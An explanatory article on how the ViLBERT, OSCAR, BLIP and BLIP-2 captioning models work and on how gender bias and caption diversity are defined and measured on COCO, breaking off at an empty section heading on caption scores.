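# Gender bias and diversity in captions from ViLBERT, OSCAR, BLIP and BLIP-2

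## What does a captioning model do, and what do bias and diversity mean here?

An image captioning model produces a sentence that describes a picture. Search engines index images by their captions, and the use researchers cite most often is describing pictures to blind and low-vision people. Researchers have applied ViLBERT (2019), OSCAR (2020), BLIP (2022) and BLIP-2 (2023) to captioning. All four depend on vision-language pretraining, which means training one model on many image-text pairs before adapting it to a task such as captioning. Researchers have criticised captions from models of this kind for describing men and women differently and for varying less than the captions people write. In this literature, "bias" and "diversity" each cover several separate things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

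### From a photograph to a sentence

Given a photograph of a person seen from behind, walking down a wet street under an umbrella, a captioning system works in two stages, as Wang, Barocas and colleagues explain in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022). First, a computer vision model turns the pixels into image features, which are lists of numbers that encode what the picture contains. Some systems add labels such as "umbrella" or "street". A language model then uses the features to generate the caption one word at a time. In all four models the language part is a transformer, a neural network that weighs the image features and all the earlier words at each step, then assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Generation stops when it produces an end marker.

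Suppose the caption so far is only "a". The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word after "a" | Probability | Likeliest word after that | Its probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.40 | holding | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| person | 0.30 | holding | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| man | 0.20 | holding | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| umbrella | 0.06 | on | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| all other words | 0.04 | | | |

A decoding rule turns these probabilities into a caption. Greedy decoding takes the most likely word at each step, so it starts with "a woman holding". Beam search keeps the few most probable partial captions and returns the best finished one. If it keeps two, it extends both "a woman" and "a person", and "a person holding" (0.24) is now more probable than "a woman holding" (0.20). Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen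 threshold (*Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) has compact definitions of beam search and nucleus sampling). If the threshold is 0.8, the group here is "woman", "person" and "man", whose probabilities add up to 0.90. Dividing each probability by 0.90 gives a 44% chance of drawing "woman", 33% for "person" and 22% for "man".

So the same model can give the same photograph three different gender words depending on the decoding rule, which matters when comparing studies. In *Women Wearing Lipstick*, the main side-by-side comparison of the four models, Sabir and Padró (2023) ran BLIP with a beam of three and BLIP-2 with a beam of five. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a mild preference. Given a hundred photographs as ambiguous as this one, it would write "woman" every time, although the model never gave the word a probability above 0.40.

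Decoding also affects variety. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, found that decoding rules that maximise probability produce text that is more probable and less varied than human text. The experiments used GPT-2 Large, a text-only model, so they are only indirect evidence about captions.

### How training sets the probabilities

Training starts from human captions. At each position the model sees the image and the human-written words up to that point, and the training procedure penalises it according to how little probability it gave the word the human wrote next. The total penalty for a caption is the cross-entropy loss:

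loss = − Σ log p(next human word | earlier human words, image)

In the example, the next word adds −log 0.40, or 0.92, to the loss if the human caption continues with "woman", and −log 0.20, or 1.61, if it continues with "man". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss over the whole dataset. For pictures that the model cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the word frequencies in the human captions. If people wrote "woman" for seven in ten such umbrella pictures, training pushes the probability of "woman" towards 0.7.

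One drawback is that the model is trained only to continue human-written beginnings, while in use it has to continue its own. To address this, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, added a second stage of reinforcement learning. The model samples a whole caption, and an automatic metric (they used CIDEr) scores it against the human ones. The procedure then subtracts the score of the model's greedy caption, and makes the sampled words more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative. This raised the best CIDEr result on the standard test server from 104.9 to 114.7. The two-stage method was still in use in 2024, for instance in *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning*. However, Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, found that models optimised for CIDEr produce captions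 with little variety. Sabir and Padró used a version of OSCAR without the CIDEr stage to keep their comparison fair.

Three automatic scores come up throughout this literature:

- BLEU rewards a caption for using runs of one to four words that also occur in the reference captions (the human-written ones for the same picture), with a penalty for being too short.
- CIDEr also rewards shared runs of words, but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset and that several references have in common.
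- CLIPScore needs no references and rewards a caption whose representation lies close to that of the picture in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

A caption can score high on the first two without reading like a person's. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports a CIDEr of 146.0 for BLIP-2 and 87.6 for humans. The human figure comes from scoring one human caption against the others for the same picture. People word things differently, so a model that uses the most common wording overlaps more with their captions. Long captions score much lower. LLaVA-1.5, a newer general-purpose model, scored 69.6 when asked for a brief description and 0.3 when its captions ran to about 50 words.

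The scores also don't reliably reflect gender problems. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, gave six newer models example captions of only men or only women, and the balance of gender errors shifted while the quality scores stayed stable.

### COCO Captions and its gender imbalance

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, COCO Captions. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how it was built. The photographs came from Flickr searches for pairs of everyday objects and for types of scene. Crowdworkers wrote five captions per picture. They were told to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, avoid proper names and use at least eight words. None of the instructions dealt with gender, so each worker chose whether to write "man", "woman" or "person".

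The dataset has 123,287 training and validation pictures. According to the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021), most papers use the split Andrej Karpathy proposed: 113,287 pictures for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Sabir and Padró compared the four models on the test pictures, known as the "Karpathy test split". Although the dataset is old, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still lists it as the basis of many captioning benchmarks.

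Men outnumber women in it by about three to one according to Sabir and Padró, and by 2.25 to one according to *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022). The two sources use different methods to decide who counts as a man or a woman.

The higher figure comes from the words in captions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, labelled a picture "man" if any of its five captions contained that word and none contained "woman", and "woman" in the reverse case. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, used the resulting set and reported roughly three pictures of men for each picture of a woman. Sabir and Padró counted 930 for "man" and 291 for "woman" in the human captions of the test split, or 3.2 to one. That is a gender skew of 76%, where gender skew is the share of man-words among captions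 that use a man-word or a woman-word.

The lower figure fits labels made by looking at the people. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had three annotators judge each of 28,315 people in 15,762 validation pictures. They classed 47.4% of the pictures as male and 21.0% as female, a ratio of about 2.26 to one. If we count individual people instead of pictures, the ratio is two to one. Hirota and colleagues took their gender labels from this set.

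The two methods rarely contradict each other. Of 5,413 pictures with caption-based labels, the 2021 annotations gave the opposite gender for only 1.4%. For another 32.3%, they supported no single gender, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women. Caption writers often name a gender anyway. Burns and colleagues noticed that they would write "man" for a snowboarder whose clothing hid any sign of gender. If "man" is the usual guess in such cases, word-based counts of men will be higher. This probably explains a good part of the gap, though it is an inference from the two sets of figures.

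### Four things called bias

Go back to the umbrella photograph, and suppose that annotators who could see more of the scene labelled the person a man.

Unequal counts can only be seen across a set of captions. If a model captions the 5,000 test pictures and mentions men twice as often as women, the counts are unequal, even if every caption is correct and the pictures also show men twice as often.

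A caption gets a person's gender wrong if, for example, it reads "a woman holding an umbrella" and the person is labeled as a man. The gender error is the rate of such mistakes. It can be high even when the captions have the right totals of men and women, because a model that calls ten men women and ten women men makes twenty errors without changing the totals.

Stereotyped content is bias in the words of a caption that don't state gender. A model might get the gender right but describe a woman's clothes and a man's activity. Hirota and colleagues test for this by hiding the gender words and training a classifier to predict the gender from the rest of the caption. One OSCAR caption described someone in a white dress holding an umbrella, and even with the gender word hidden, the classifier scored "female" much higher than "male". A caption can also be biased in what it leaves out, as with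 Wang and colleagues' hypothetical system that mentions a soccer ball only when the person beside it looks masculine.

Bias amplification is how much more strongly a model's output ties gender to other content than its training data do. Burns and colleagues illustrate it with umbrellas. If 70% of the training pictures with an umbrella show a woman, a model might mention a woman in 85% of its umbrella captions. A model that reproduced the 70% exactly would still have unequal counts but no amplification. Zhao and colleagues (2017) measured bias amplification on COCO with a model that labels objects and gender but doesn't write captions. In the training data, 86.6% of object types appeared more often with men than with women. The model's predictions strengthened the existing tie for about two-thirds of the objects, and the average increase across all objects was 3.6 percentage points. For keyboards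 and computer mice, the lean towards men grew by more than ten points.

### Three things called variety

The word "diversity" is used just as loosely. In one sense, it means how many different words and sentences a model uses across a whole test set. When this diversity is low, many pictures get the same generic caption, such as "A person playing tennis", so a reader can't tell from the captions which picture is which.

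Diversity can also mean variety among captions for the same image. Wang and Chan had each model produce ten captions per image and compared them with each other. They distinguish swapping in a synonym, rearranging the sentence and expressing a different idea, and they care most about the last. In their zebra example, one person's caption places the animal near a tree, while another's describes the grass instead. Beam search, as captioning studies normally run it, returns a single caption, so this kind of variety appears only when researchers sample repeatedly or vary the input.

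Descriptive detail is how much of the picture a caption covers, often measured as the share of the picture's objects that the caption names. "A person with an umbrella" is less detailed than "a person with a red umbrella crossing a wet street beside a parked bus". A model could write long, detailed captions that all follow one template, or short ones that differ from picture to picture, so a link between gender bias and one kind of variety might not hold for the other two.

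### What two gender labels leave out

Nearly all of these studies sort people into men and women by appearance. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for auditing image datasets, states that its labels record perceived gender expression and that nobody can infer gender identity or sex assigned at birth from an image. Nobody asked the people in the COCO photographs how they identify. Non-binary people have no category, and people who look unconventional are the most likely to be dropped from the data. In the 2021 annotations, contradictory labels were most common for children, people with hidden faces and people who did not fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Sabir and Padró acknowledge the simplification, as do Hirota and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues were still using two labels in September 2026.

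Many pictures also support neither label. *BioPro* (2025) uses 3,410 COCO images marked "unsure", along with 10,780 that have a clear label, and measures how often a model uses a gendered word for people whose gender is not visible. Most studies leave such pictures out. These studies also tend to count a neutral word as correct, which is reasonable for a person seen from behind but lets a model lower its gender error by writing "person" everywhere. Xiang and colleagues also count neutral words as correct. Without example captions, their six models had error rates for men and women that differed by less than two percentage points on COCO, but interpreting such a small gap requires knowing how often each model mentions gender.

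## How do ViLBERT and OSCAR work, and how are captions obtained from them?

ViLBERT (August 2019) and OSCAR (April 2020) both extend BERT, a text-only transformer from 2018, to pictures. BERT learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. This makes it hard to use for writing captions, because a caption generator has no words yet to the right of the one it is choosing. OSCAR's developers, at Microsoft and the University of Washington, adapted their model to write from left to right. ViLBERT's developers did not, and the origin of the "ViLBERT captions" in the bias literature is unclear.

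### ViLBERT's two streams

*ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) represents a picture as a list of regions. An object detector called Faster R-CNN draws boxes around objects, and ViLBERT keeps between 10 and 36 boxes with high confidence scores. For the umbrella photograph, these might contain the person, the umbrella, the street and a parked bicycle. Each box yields one vector, the average of the detector's internal features within it. Regions have no natural order, so the model adds a second vector for the box's position, which encodes the coordinates of two opposite corners and the share of the picture that the box covers. Another vector represents the whole picture.

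Words and regions then pass through separate stacks of transformer layers. The text stream starts from the weights of a BERT model trained on books and English Wikipedia. The image stream has fewer layers because region features already come from a deep network and need less further processing than words do. The two streams exchange information only at certain layers, through a mechanism called co-attention.

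In an ordinary transformer layer, every item in a sequence produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each item's query with the keys of all items and uses the results as weights for averaging the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked as rows, d is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Co-attention uses the same formula but swaps the keys and values between the streams:

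- text stream: softmax(Q_text K_imageᵀ / √d) V_image
- image stream: softmax(Q_image K_textᵀ / √d) V_text

The layer compares each word's query with the regions' keys, and each region's query with the words' keys. Suppose the query for the word "umbrella" gets scores of 2, 1 and 0 (invented numbers) against the regions for the umbrella, the person and the street. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then adds the weighted average of the three regions' values to the vector for "umbrella", so that vector now carries information about what this umbrella looks like and, to a lesser degree, about who is holding it.

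To test the design, Lu, Batra and colleagues trained a single-stream version in which words and regions share all layers. It scored 68.9% on a standard test of questions about pictures, compared with 70.6% for ViLBERT.

### What ViLBERT learns from

The pretraining data are about 3.1 million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures with their alt text, the description that a web page stores for people who can't see the picture. A program gathered and cleaned the pairs, so many of the texts don't read like captions. ViLBERT trains on three kinds of prediction:

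- Masked words. The procedure selects about 15% of the words and hides most of them, and the model predicts the originals from the remaining words and the picture.
- Masked regions. The procedure also selects about 15% of the regions and sets the features of nine in ten of these to zero. The model doesn't reconstruct the features. It predicts how likely each object class is for the region, and the target is the detector's own set of probabilities. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(c) log [p(c) / q(c)], where p(c) is the probability the detector gives to class c and q(c) is the model's. It is zero when the two agree.
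- Matching. The model sees a picture and a text and predicts whether they belong together. For the mismatched examples, the procedure replaces either the picture or the text with a random one. The prediction uses one summary vector for the picture and one for the text, multiplied element by element.

After pretraining, Lu, Batra and colleagues adapted the model to four tasks: answering questions about pictures, answering commonsense questions about film scenes and justifying the answers, finding the region a phrase refers to, and finding the picture that fits a caption. For each task, they added little more than a layer that outputs scores. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the pretrained model ranked the right picture first 58.2% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the same architecture without pretraining.

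Captioning was not among ViLBERT's tasks. Lu, Batra and colleagues say it is unclear how to decode text from the model and that beam search does not apply. Beam search requires the probability of each word based only on the earlier words, which ViLBERT is not trained to predict.

Lu, Batra and colleagues sampled some descriptions from ViLBERT to see what it had learned. They started with a text made up entirely of masked positions, then repeatedly redrew one word at a time, given all the others. One result begins "Happy young successful business woman in all black suit", which sounds like a stock-photo label. It is only one example, but it shows the sort of language about people that a model can learn from web alt text. The researchers warned that the samples were unlikely to be good without training on human-written captions.

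### The 12-in-1 version

Later papers that report ViLBERT captions usually credit a multi-task version of the model. Lu, Goswami and colleagues described this version in *12-in-1* in December 2019 and presented it at a conference in 2020. They trained one ViLBERT on 12 datasets at once, covering four kinds of task: answering questions from a fixed list of answers, finding the picture that matches a caption, finding the image region that matches a phrase, and judging whether a statement about one or more pictures is true. All tasks share the ViLBERT layers, which feed into six small output networks. An extra input marker identifies each example's dataset.

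One model with 270 million parameters replaced 12 separate models with about 3 billion in total, and the average score rose from 67.0 to 69.1. To keep the tests fair, Lu, Goswami and colleagues removed each task's test pictures from the training data of all the other tasks, which shrank the training data by about 11%.

They also changed the pretraining so that when a region is hidden, other regions that overlap it substantially are hidden too, since these would reveal what it contains. The model therefore has to rely more on the text to work out what is in the picture. This improved the scores, but it also rewards the model more for knowing which objects tend to go with which words. Nobody seems to have tested whether it strengthens gender associations.

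Each of the six output networks produces a probability for each listed answer, a match score for a picture and a caption, a score for each region, or a classification of a statement, so none of them generates text. Lu, Goswami and colleagues call these tasks "discriminative", meaning that the model chooses among given options, and list image captioning among the types of task they excluded.

### OSCAR's object tags

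*Oscar* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) addresses weaknesses in models such as ViLBERT. The training data show which text belongs to which picture, but not which word belongs to which region. Detectors also draw many overlapping boxes. If a dog is lying on a couch, the box for the couch contains most of the dog, so the two regions have similar features.

Their solution was to give the model the names of the detected objects as text. Each training example is a triple:

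- w, the words of the caption
- q, the object tags, such as "person", "umbrella" and "bicycle"
- v, the region features, each with its position

OSCAR feeds the caption words, object tags and region features into a single BERT-style transformer, where every item can attend to every other. The tags and caption use the same BERT word vectors, so the tag "umbrella" and the caption word "umbrella" start with the same vector, and related words such as "bike" and "bicycle" start with similar ones. Each tag also comes from the same detector as the region features, which makes it comparatively easy for the model to connect the tag with its region. Li and colleagues call the tags "anchor points" because they link caption words to image regions.

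The link is often missing, though. According to the OSCAR paper, only 49.7% of image-text pairs in COCO share at least one object, and only 22.2% share two or more. When a pair shares none, the model has to rely on related words or on the region features.

OSCAR's pretraining adds up two losses. The masked token loss works like BERT's, but it covers tags as well as words. If h is the sequence of words and tags together, the procedure hides each item with a probability of 15%, and the loss for a hidden item hᵢ is

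L_MTL = − log p(hᵢ | all other words and tags, v)

For the contrastive loss, the procedure replaces the tags with those of a random other example half of the time. The model then has to predict whether the tags are the original ones (y = 1) or not (y = 0):

L_C = − log p(y | w, q, v)

OSCAR's pre-training corpus has 6.5 million image-text pairs with 4.1 million different pictures, most of them from Conceptual Captions. Roughly 30% of the texts come from question-answering datasets, and 560,000 are human captions from COCO. OSCAR is therefore trained on COCO's language, including any gender habits of its caption writers, before it is fine-tuned for captioning.

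### How OSCAR writes a caption

Li and colleagues adapted OSCAR from filling gaps to writing captions by changing which items can attend to which. During fine-tuning on COCO, a caption word can attend to all the tags, all the regions and the caption words before it, but not to those after it. Tags and regions can't attend to the caption, because they could then pass on information about later words. The procedure still hides about 15% of the caption's words, up to a maximum of three. Because the model can't use the later words, predicting a hidden word is the same task as predicting the next word.

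The model generates a caption one word at a time, as is usual, with a mask in place of the next word. It first takes as input the regions, the tags, a start marker and one mask, in that order. After the decoding rule picks a word, that word replaces the mask and a new mask follows it.

Li and colleagues used beam search with a beam of five. They reported these scores on the COCO test pictures in 2020, alongside earlier systems:

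| Model | BLEU-4, cross-entropy only | CIDEr, cross-entropy only | BLEU-4, after CIDEr stage | CIDEr, after CIDEr stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD (2018), no vision-language pretraining | 36.2 | 113.5 | 36.3 | 120.1 |
| VLP (2019), pretrained, no tags | 36.5 | 117.7 | 39.5 | 129.3 |
| OSCAR base | 36.5 | 123.7 | 40.5 | 137.6 |
| OSCAR large | 37.4 | 127.8 | 41.7 | 140.0 |

The cross-entropy columns are the relevant ones for the bias comparison, because Sabir and Padró used that version of OSCAR.

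The tags account for much of the improvement. In a shorter pretraining run, the base model reached a CIDEr of 115.6 without tags and 123.4 with tags from a detector trained on Visual Genome, a dataset with labels for a wide range of objects. Tags from a detector trained on Open Images gave 119.5, although that detector was more precise. Li and colleagues suspect that the variety of objects mattered more. In their examples, the captions written with tags are also more detailed. *VinVL* (2021), a successor to OSCAR, combined a better object detector with an improved version of OSCAR's pretraining and raised the results on every task it covered.

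### Could the tags carry gender associations?

Tags might also pass associations between objects and gender into the captions. This is a hypothesis, since Li and colleagues did not analyse gender, but the model's design suggests several ways it could happen.

The most direct route is through the prediction of the gender word. When OSCAR predicts "man" or "woman" for the person under the umbrella, it can attend to every tag. If "handbag" is among them, and captions of pictures with handbags mostly contain "woman", then using the tag lowers the training loss, even when the person's appearance gives no clue. The tag is also a more consistent signal than the region features, because its word vector is the same whatever the handbag looks like.

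BERT's word vectors could add associations from books and Wikipedia before any training on images. The contrastive loss might also contribute. If skateboards appear mostly with men in the data, a caption about a woman paired with the tag "skateboard" is slightly more likely to be a mismatch, so learning this pattern helps the model detect a few more of the replaced tags. The people who labelled Visual Genome also used names such as "man" and "woman" for objects, so a detector trained on those names can add its guess about gender to the tags.

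There are reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Li and colleagues limited which inputs the caption words could attend to, using a model without vision-language pretraining that had to find the right caption for a picture. The model ranked the right caption first 75.4% of the time with regions alone, 32.3% with tags alone, and 77.3% with both, so most of the information came from the regions. A model can also learn the same associations from region features, because the features of a handbag differ from those of a skateboard. ViLBERT even has to predict object classes from the surrounding text. So tags may make an association easier to learn without being necessary for it. In Sabir and Padró's comparison, OSCAR's overall gender skew is about the same as that of BLIP, which uses no tags, but the two models differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence about tags.

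To test directly whether OSCAR's tags affect the gender word in a caption, one could keep the picture's regions fixed, swap the tag "handbag" for "skateboard", and count how often the gender word changes. Comparing OSCAR's gender errors with those of the version without tags would also help.

### Where the "ViLBERT captions" came from

Sabir and Padró list ViLBERT among seven captioning models and cite the 12-in-1 paper for it, although that model cannot write captions. The captions probably come from Sabir's earlier work on re-ranking, which means choosing the best of several candidate captions for a picture.

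Sabir, Moreno-Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Belief Revision based Caption Re-ranker with Visual Semantic Information*, took the top 20 beam-search candidates for each COCO test picture from two systems. One was a transformer built for captioning. They describe the other as ViLBERT fine-tuned on 12 datasets but don't say what generated its text. The slides for their conference talk label ViLBERT as a pretrained model with the 12-in-1 datasets. In the slides' diagrams, the captioning transformer has decoder layers that output a sentence, whereas ViLBERT has only its two streams and takes a caption as an input.

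Two related papers don't fill the gap. Sabir, Moreno-Noguer and Padró (2023), in *Visual Semantic Relatedness Dataset for Image Captioning*, used ViLBERT with a beam of nine to "generate" 45,000 captions, nine for each of the 5,000 test pictures. The paper's baseline scores are identical to those of 2022, with a CIDEr of 110.4 for greedy decoding and 111.5 for the best beam. Sabir (2022), in *Word to Sentence Visual Semantic Similarity for Caption Generation*, reports a CIDEr of only 102.7, though the captions appear to be the same set because the number of distinct words and the average length match exactly. The captioning transformer's score is also lower in that paper, by nearly the same proportion, so the difference probably comes from the scoring.

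The candidate captions look like the output of a generator, although 12-in-1 could also use its match score to pick the best caption for each picture from a human-written pool. Two candidates for the same street scene differ mainly in calling a vehicle a "truck" or a "van", which is typical of beam search. The captions also use only 894 distinct words, against 3,425 in the human captions, which would be odd if a system had copied them from people. If 12-in-1 only ranked candidates from another captioning model, that other model wrote the captions.

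More likely, somebody added a caption generator. They could have fine-tuned ViLBERT's weights to predict words from left to right, as Li and colleagues did with OSCAR, or trained a separate generator on the region features that 12-in-1 uses, an option that public captioning code supported. In the second case, ViLBERT's co-attention layers might not have been used to produce the captions. The CIDEr of 111.5 is close to the 113.5 that BUTD reached with cross-entropy training alone, so the generator was probably trained on COCO captions without a CIDEr stage. We can't tell from the published scores which method was used.

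The "ViLBERT" results describe a real set of captions, but they can't be attributed to ViLBERT's design or its web data because the system that generated the captions is unknown. Their gender skew is slightly higher than in the other three models (69% against 66% to 67%), and the unknown generator could account for the whole difference. The captions are also of lower quality than OSCAR's, with a CIDEr of 111.5 against 123.7 or 127.8, so a contrast between the two may reflect how well each system describes pictures in general. OSCAR's results are easier to interpret because Li and colleagues documented how it captions pictures. Anyone repeating the comparison could fine-tune ViLBERT in the same way and publish the code.

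## How do BLIP and BLIP-2 work, and what did they change?

BLIP (January 2022) and BLIP-2 (January 2023) both come from Salesforce Research, with Junnan Li as first author. Unlike OSCAR, BLIP learns to write captions during pretraining, and it trains partly on captions written by an earlier copy of the model. BLIP-2 generates captions with a large language model already trained on text alone.

### One text model with three uses

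ViLBERT and OSCAR depend on an object detector. BLIP instead uses a vision transformer, which divides the picture into a grid of small squares called patches, turns each patch into a vector and lets the patches attend to one another. It produces no boxes or object tags, so if the person under the umbrella carries a handbag, the text side receives only image features, not the word "handbag".

According to *BLIP* (2022), most earlier models did well either at understanding tasks, such as finding the picture that fits a caption, or at generating text, but seldom at both. BLIP's text transformer can do both because it runs in three modes, which Salesforce describes in a blog post:

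- As a plain text encoder, it processes a text without the picture and produces one summary vector.
- As an image-grounded encoder, it has an extra cross-attention layer in every block. The words supply the queries and the patches supply the keys and values, as in ViLBERT's text stream. The output shows whether the text fits the picture.
- As an image-grounded decoder, it also uses cross-attention, but each word can attend only to the words before it. This mode writes captions.

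The encoder and decoder share all their weights except those of the self-attention layers, where words attend to other words. These layers are separate because the encoder uses the words on both sides of each word, while the decoder has to predict the next word from the earlier ones.

### The three losses

BLIP's pretraining minimises the sum of a contrastive loss, a matching loss and a language-modelling loss. The first two follow those of ALBEF, an earlier model from the same group (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, *Align before Fuse*, 2021).

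The contrastive loss brings the summary vectors of a picture and its own text close together. If s(I, T) is the similarity between picture I and text T, the model's probability that text Tⱼ belongs to the picture is

p(Tⱼ | I) = exp(s(I, Tⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(s(I, Tₖ) / τ)

where the sum runs over many candidate texts and τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The loss averages this direction with the reverse one, from text to picture:

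L_ITC = − ½ [log p(T | I) + log p(I | T)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the umbrella photograph has a similarity of 0.6 with its own caption, "a woman holding an umbrella", 0.5 with "a person in the rain" and 0.1 with "a bowl of fruit". With τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and the picture-to-text part of the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.32.

The second text also fits the picture, but this formula counts it as wrong. ALBEF therefore keeps a slowly changing copy of the model and uses the copy's predictions as part of the training target, with a weight of 0.4. BLIP adopts this idea for its contrastive loss. The copy's predictions can include content that the original text left out, such as "young woman" in one of the ALBEF paper's examples. This reduces the harm from incomplete web text, but it could also reinforce a wrong guess about a person, because the target comes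 partly from the model itself.

For the matching loss, the image-grounded encoder outputs a probability p that the picture and text belong together, with y = 1 for a true pair and y = 0 for a false one:

L_ITM = − [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The procedure deliberately makes the false pairs difficult. It draws them from the same batch of examples and favors texts that the contrastive part already rates as similar to the picture. A false text for the umbrella photograph might then be "a man holding an umbrella", which differs from the true caption in one word. Training on such a pair rewards the model for using any cue that separates men from women in the data, whether the person's body or the handbag.

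The language-modelling loss is the cross-entropy loss from the first section, now applied in pretraining, so the decoder learns to generate text from left to right before any fine-tuning.

### How BLIP cleans its training text

BLIP's larger training set has 129 million pictures. About 115 million come from LAION-400M, a collection of web pictures with their alt text, and most of the others come from smaller web collections. COCO and Visual Genome supply pictures with human-written descriptions. Web text often describes pictures poorly, so BLIP uses a captioner and a filter to improve it. Both start as copies of a BLIP model already trained on the uncleaned data.

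Salesforce illustrates the process with a photograph of a cake whose web text is "blue sky bakery in sunset park":

1. The team fine-tunes the captioner, an image-grounded decoder, on COCO with the language-modelling loss. It separately fine-tunes the filter, an image-grounded encoder, on COCO with the contrastive and matching losses.
2. The captioner writes a new caption for the photograph: "chocolate cake with cream frosting and chocolate sprinkles on top".
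3. The filter checks both texts against the picture. It rejects the bakery text, which might be true but describes nothing visible, and accepts the new caption.
4. The photograph goes back into the training set with the new caption only. Had the filter accepted both texts, both would have stayed, and had it rejected both, the picture would have dropped out.
5. A new BLIP model trains on the cleaned web pairs together with the human-written ones.

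The first step matters most for captions of people. The captioner learned its style from COCO, so it describes web pictures the way COCO's crowdworkers would. This probably removes some stock-photo phrases, like the "successful business woman" in ViLBERT's sample, but it probably also spreads the crowdworkers' habit of guessing a gender to millions of other pictures. The filter is unlikely to correct these guesses, since it learned from the same captions. These are inferences from the design, as BLIP's experiments measured retrieval and caption quality but not gender.

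In one experiment, the captioner and filter shared weights during fine-tuning. The filter then rejected only 8% of the synthetic captions, compared with 25% when the team fine-tuned the two separately, and the final model performed worse. The team attributes this to confirmation bias, meaning that a filter that shares weights with the captioner is less likely to reject the captioner's mistakes.

### Beam search or nucleus sampling for the synthetic captions

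The captioner can choose its words by beam search or nucleus sampling. BLIP compares the two by training a new model on each set of cleaned data, using the smaller training set of 14 million pictures. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO after fine-tuning and on NoCaps, a test set with many kinds of objects that COCO's captions don't cover.

| Synthetic captions | Share the filter rejected | CIDEr, COCO | CIDEr, NoCaps |
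|---|---|---|---|
| None, web text unfiltered | n/a | 127.8 | 102.2 |
| Beam search | 19% | 128.9 | 103.5 |
| Nucleus sampling | 25% | 129.7 | 105.1 |

The filter rejected more captions from nucleus sampling than from beam search, yet the model trained on the remaining nucleus-sampled captions did better. BLIP suggests that this is because beam search tends to produce safe captions that are already common in the data, so the next model learns little from them. Sampled captions are more varied and surprising, so they carry more new information.

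The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The gain from sampling is larger on NoCaps (1.6 points) than on COCO (0.8), as one would expect if variety mostly helps with unfamiliar objects. But the differences are small, and the experiment did not vary diversity while holding everything else fixed. The noise figures also come from the filter itself, so they may miss errors that the filter shares with the captioner.

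The result applies to captions used as training material. A person who relies on a caption to know what is in a picture may well prefer the safe one. The BLIP captions in Sabir and Padró's comparison come from beam search.

### BLIP-2's query transformer

BLIP trains its image and text parts together, so moving to a better language model means retraining much of the system, as *From Pixels to Prompts* points out. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of that retraining by freezing an existing image encoder and language model (keeping their weights fixed during pretraining) and training a small transformer to connect them.

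This connecting part, the query transformer or Q-Former, has 188 million parameters and starts from BERT's weights. Its input includes 32 learned query vectors, which are the same for every picture. In every second block, the queries attend to the features from the image encoder. They come out as 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, which contain information about the specific picture. One of the two image encoders tested, CLIP's ViT-L/14, produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so the Q-Former's output is about 9% of the size of the encoder's.

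Pretraining has two stages. In the first, which lasts 250,000 steps, there is no language model yet. The query transformer trains on three losses adapted from BLIP, and for each one the procedure changes which items can attend to which:

- For the contrastive loss, queries and words can't attend to each other. The procedure compares the text's summary vector with each of the 32 query outputs and uses the highest similarity.
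- For text generation, each word can attend to the queries and the earlier words, while the queries attend only to one another. The words have no direct access to the image encoder, so everything a caption mentions has to pass through the queries.
- For matching, all queries and words can attend to each other. A classifier scores each query output, and the procedure averages the 32 scores.

In the second stage, which lasts 80,000 steps, BLIP-2 attaches the language model. A single linear layer converts the 32 query outputs to the length of the language model's word vectors. These vectors go before the text, and the language model processes them like 32 words of a prompt. It then predicts the caption, and the error passes back through its fixed weights to adjust the query transformer, which learns to produce vectors that lead the language model to the right words.

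Li and colleagues tried two families of language model. Meta's OPT is trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. Google's FlanT5 was also trained on instructions and has a separate encoder and decoder. For FlanT5, they split each caption, gave the first part to the encoder along with the visual vectors, and trained the decoder to produce the rest.

Without the first stage, both kinds of language model answered questions about pictures much less accurately, and the version with OPT got drastically worse as training went on. The whole process took little compute for its time, with the largest model training in less than nine days on one machine with 16 GPUs. Salesforce notes that with an 11-billion-parameter language model, training updates less than 2% of the total parameters.

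BLIP-2 is also trained partly on captions generated by BLIP. It uses the same 129 million pictures as BLIP, and the large BLIP captioner generated ten captions for each web picture. CLIP ranked these and the original web text by how well they matched the picture, and the team kept the top two. Any patterns in how BLIP describes people can therefore carry over to BLIP-2, whatever language model it uses.

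### Caption scores and the version in the bias comparison

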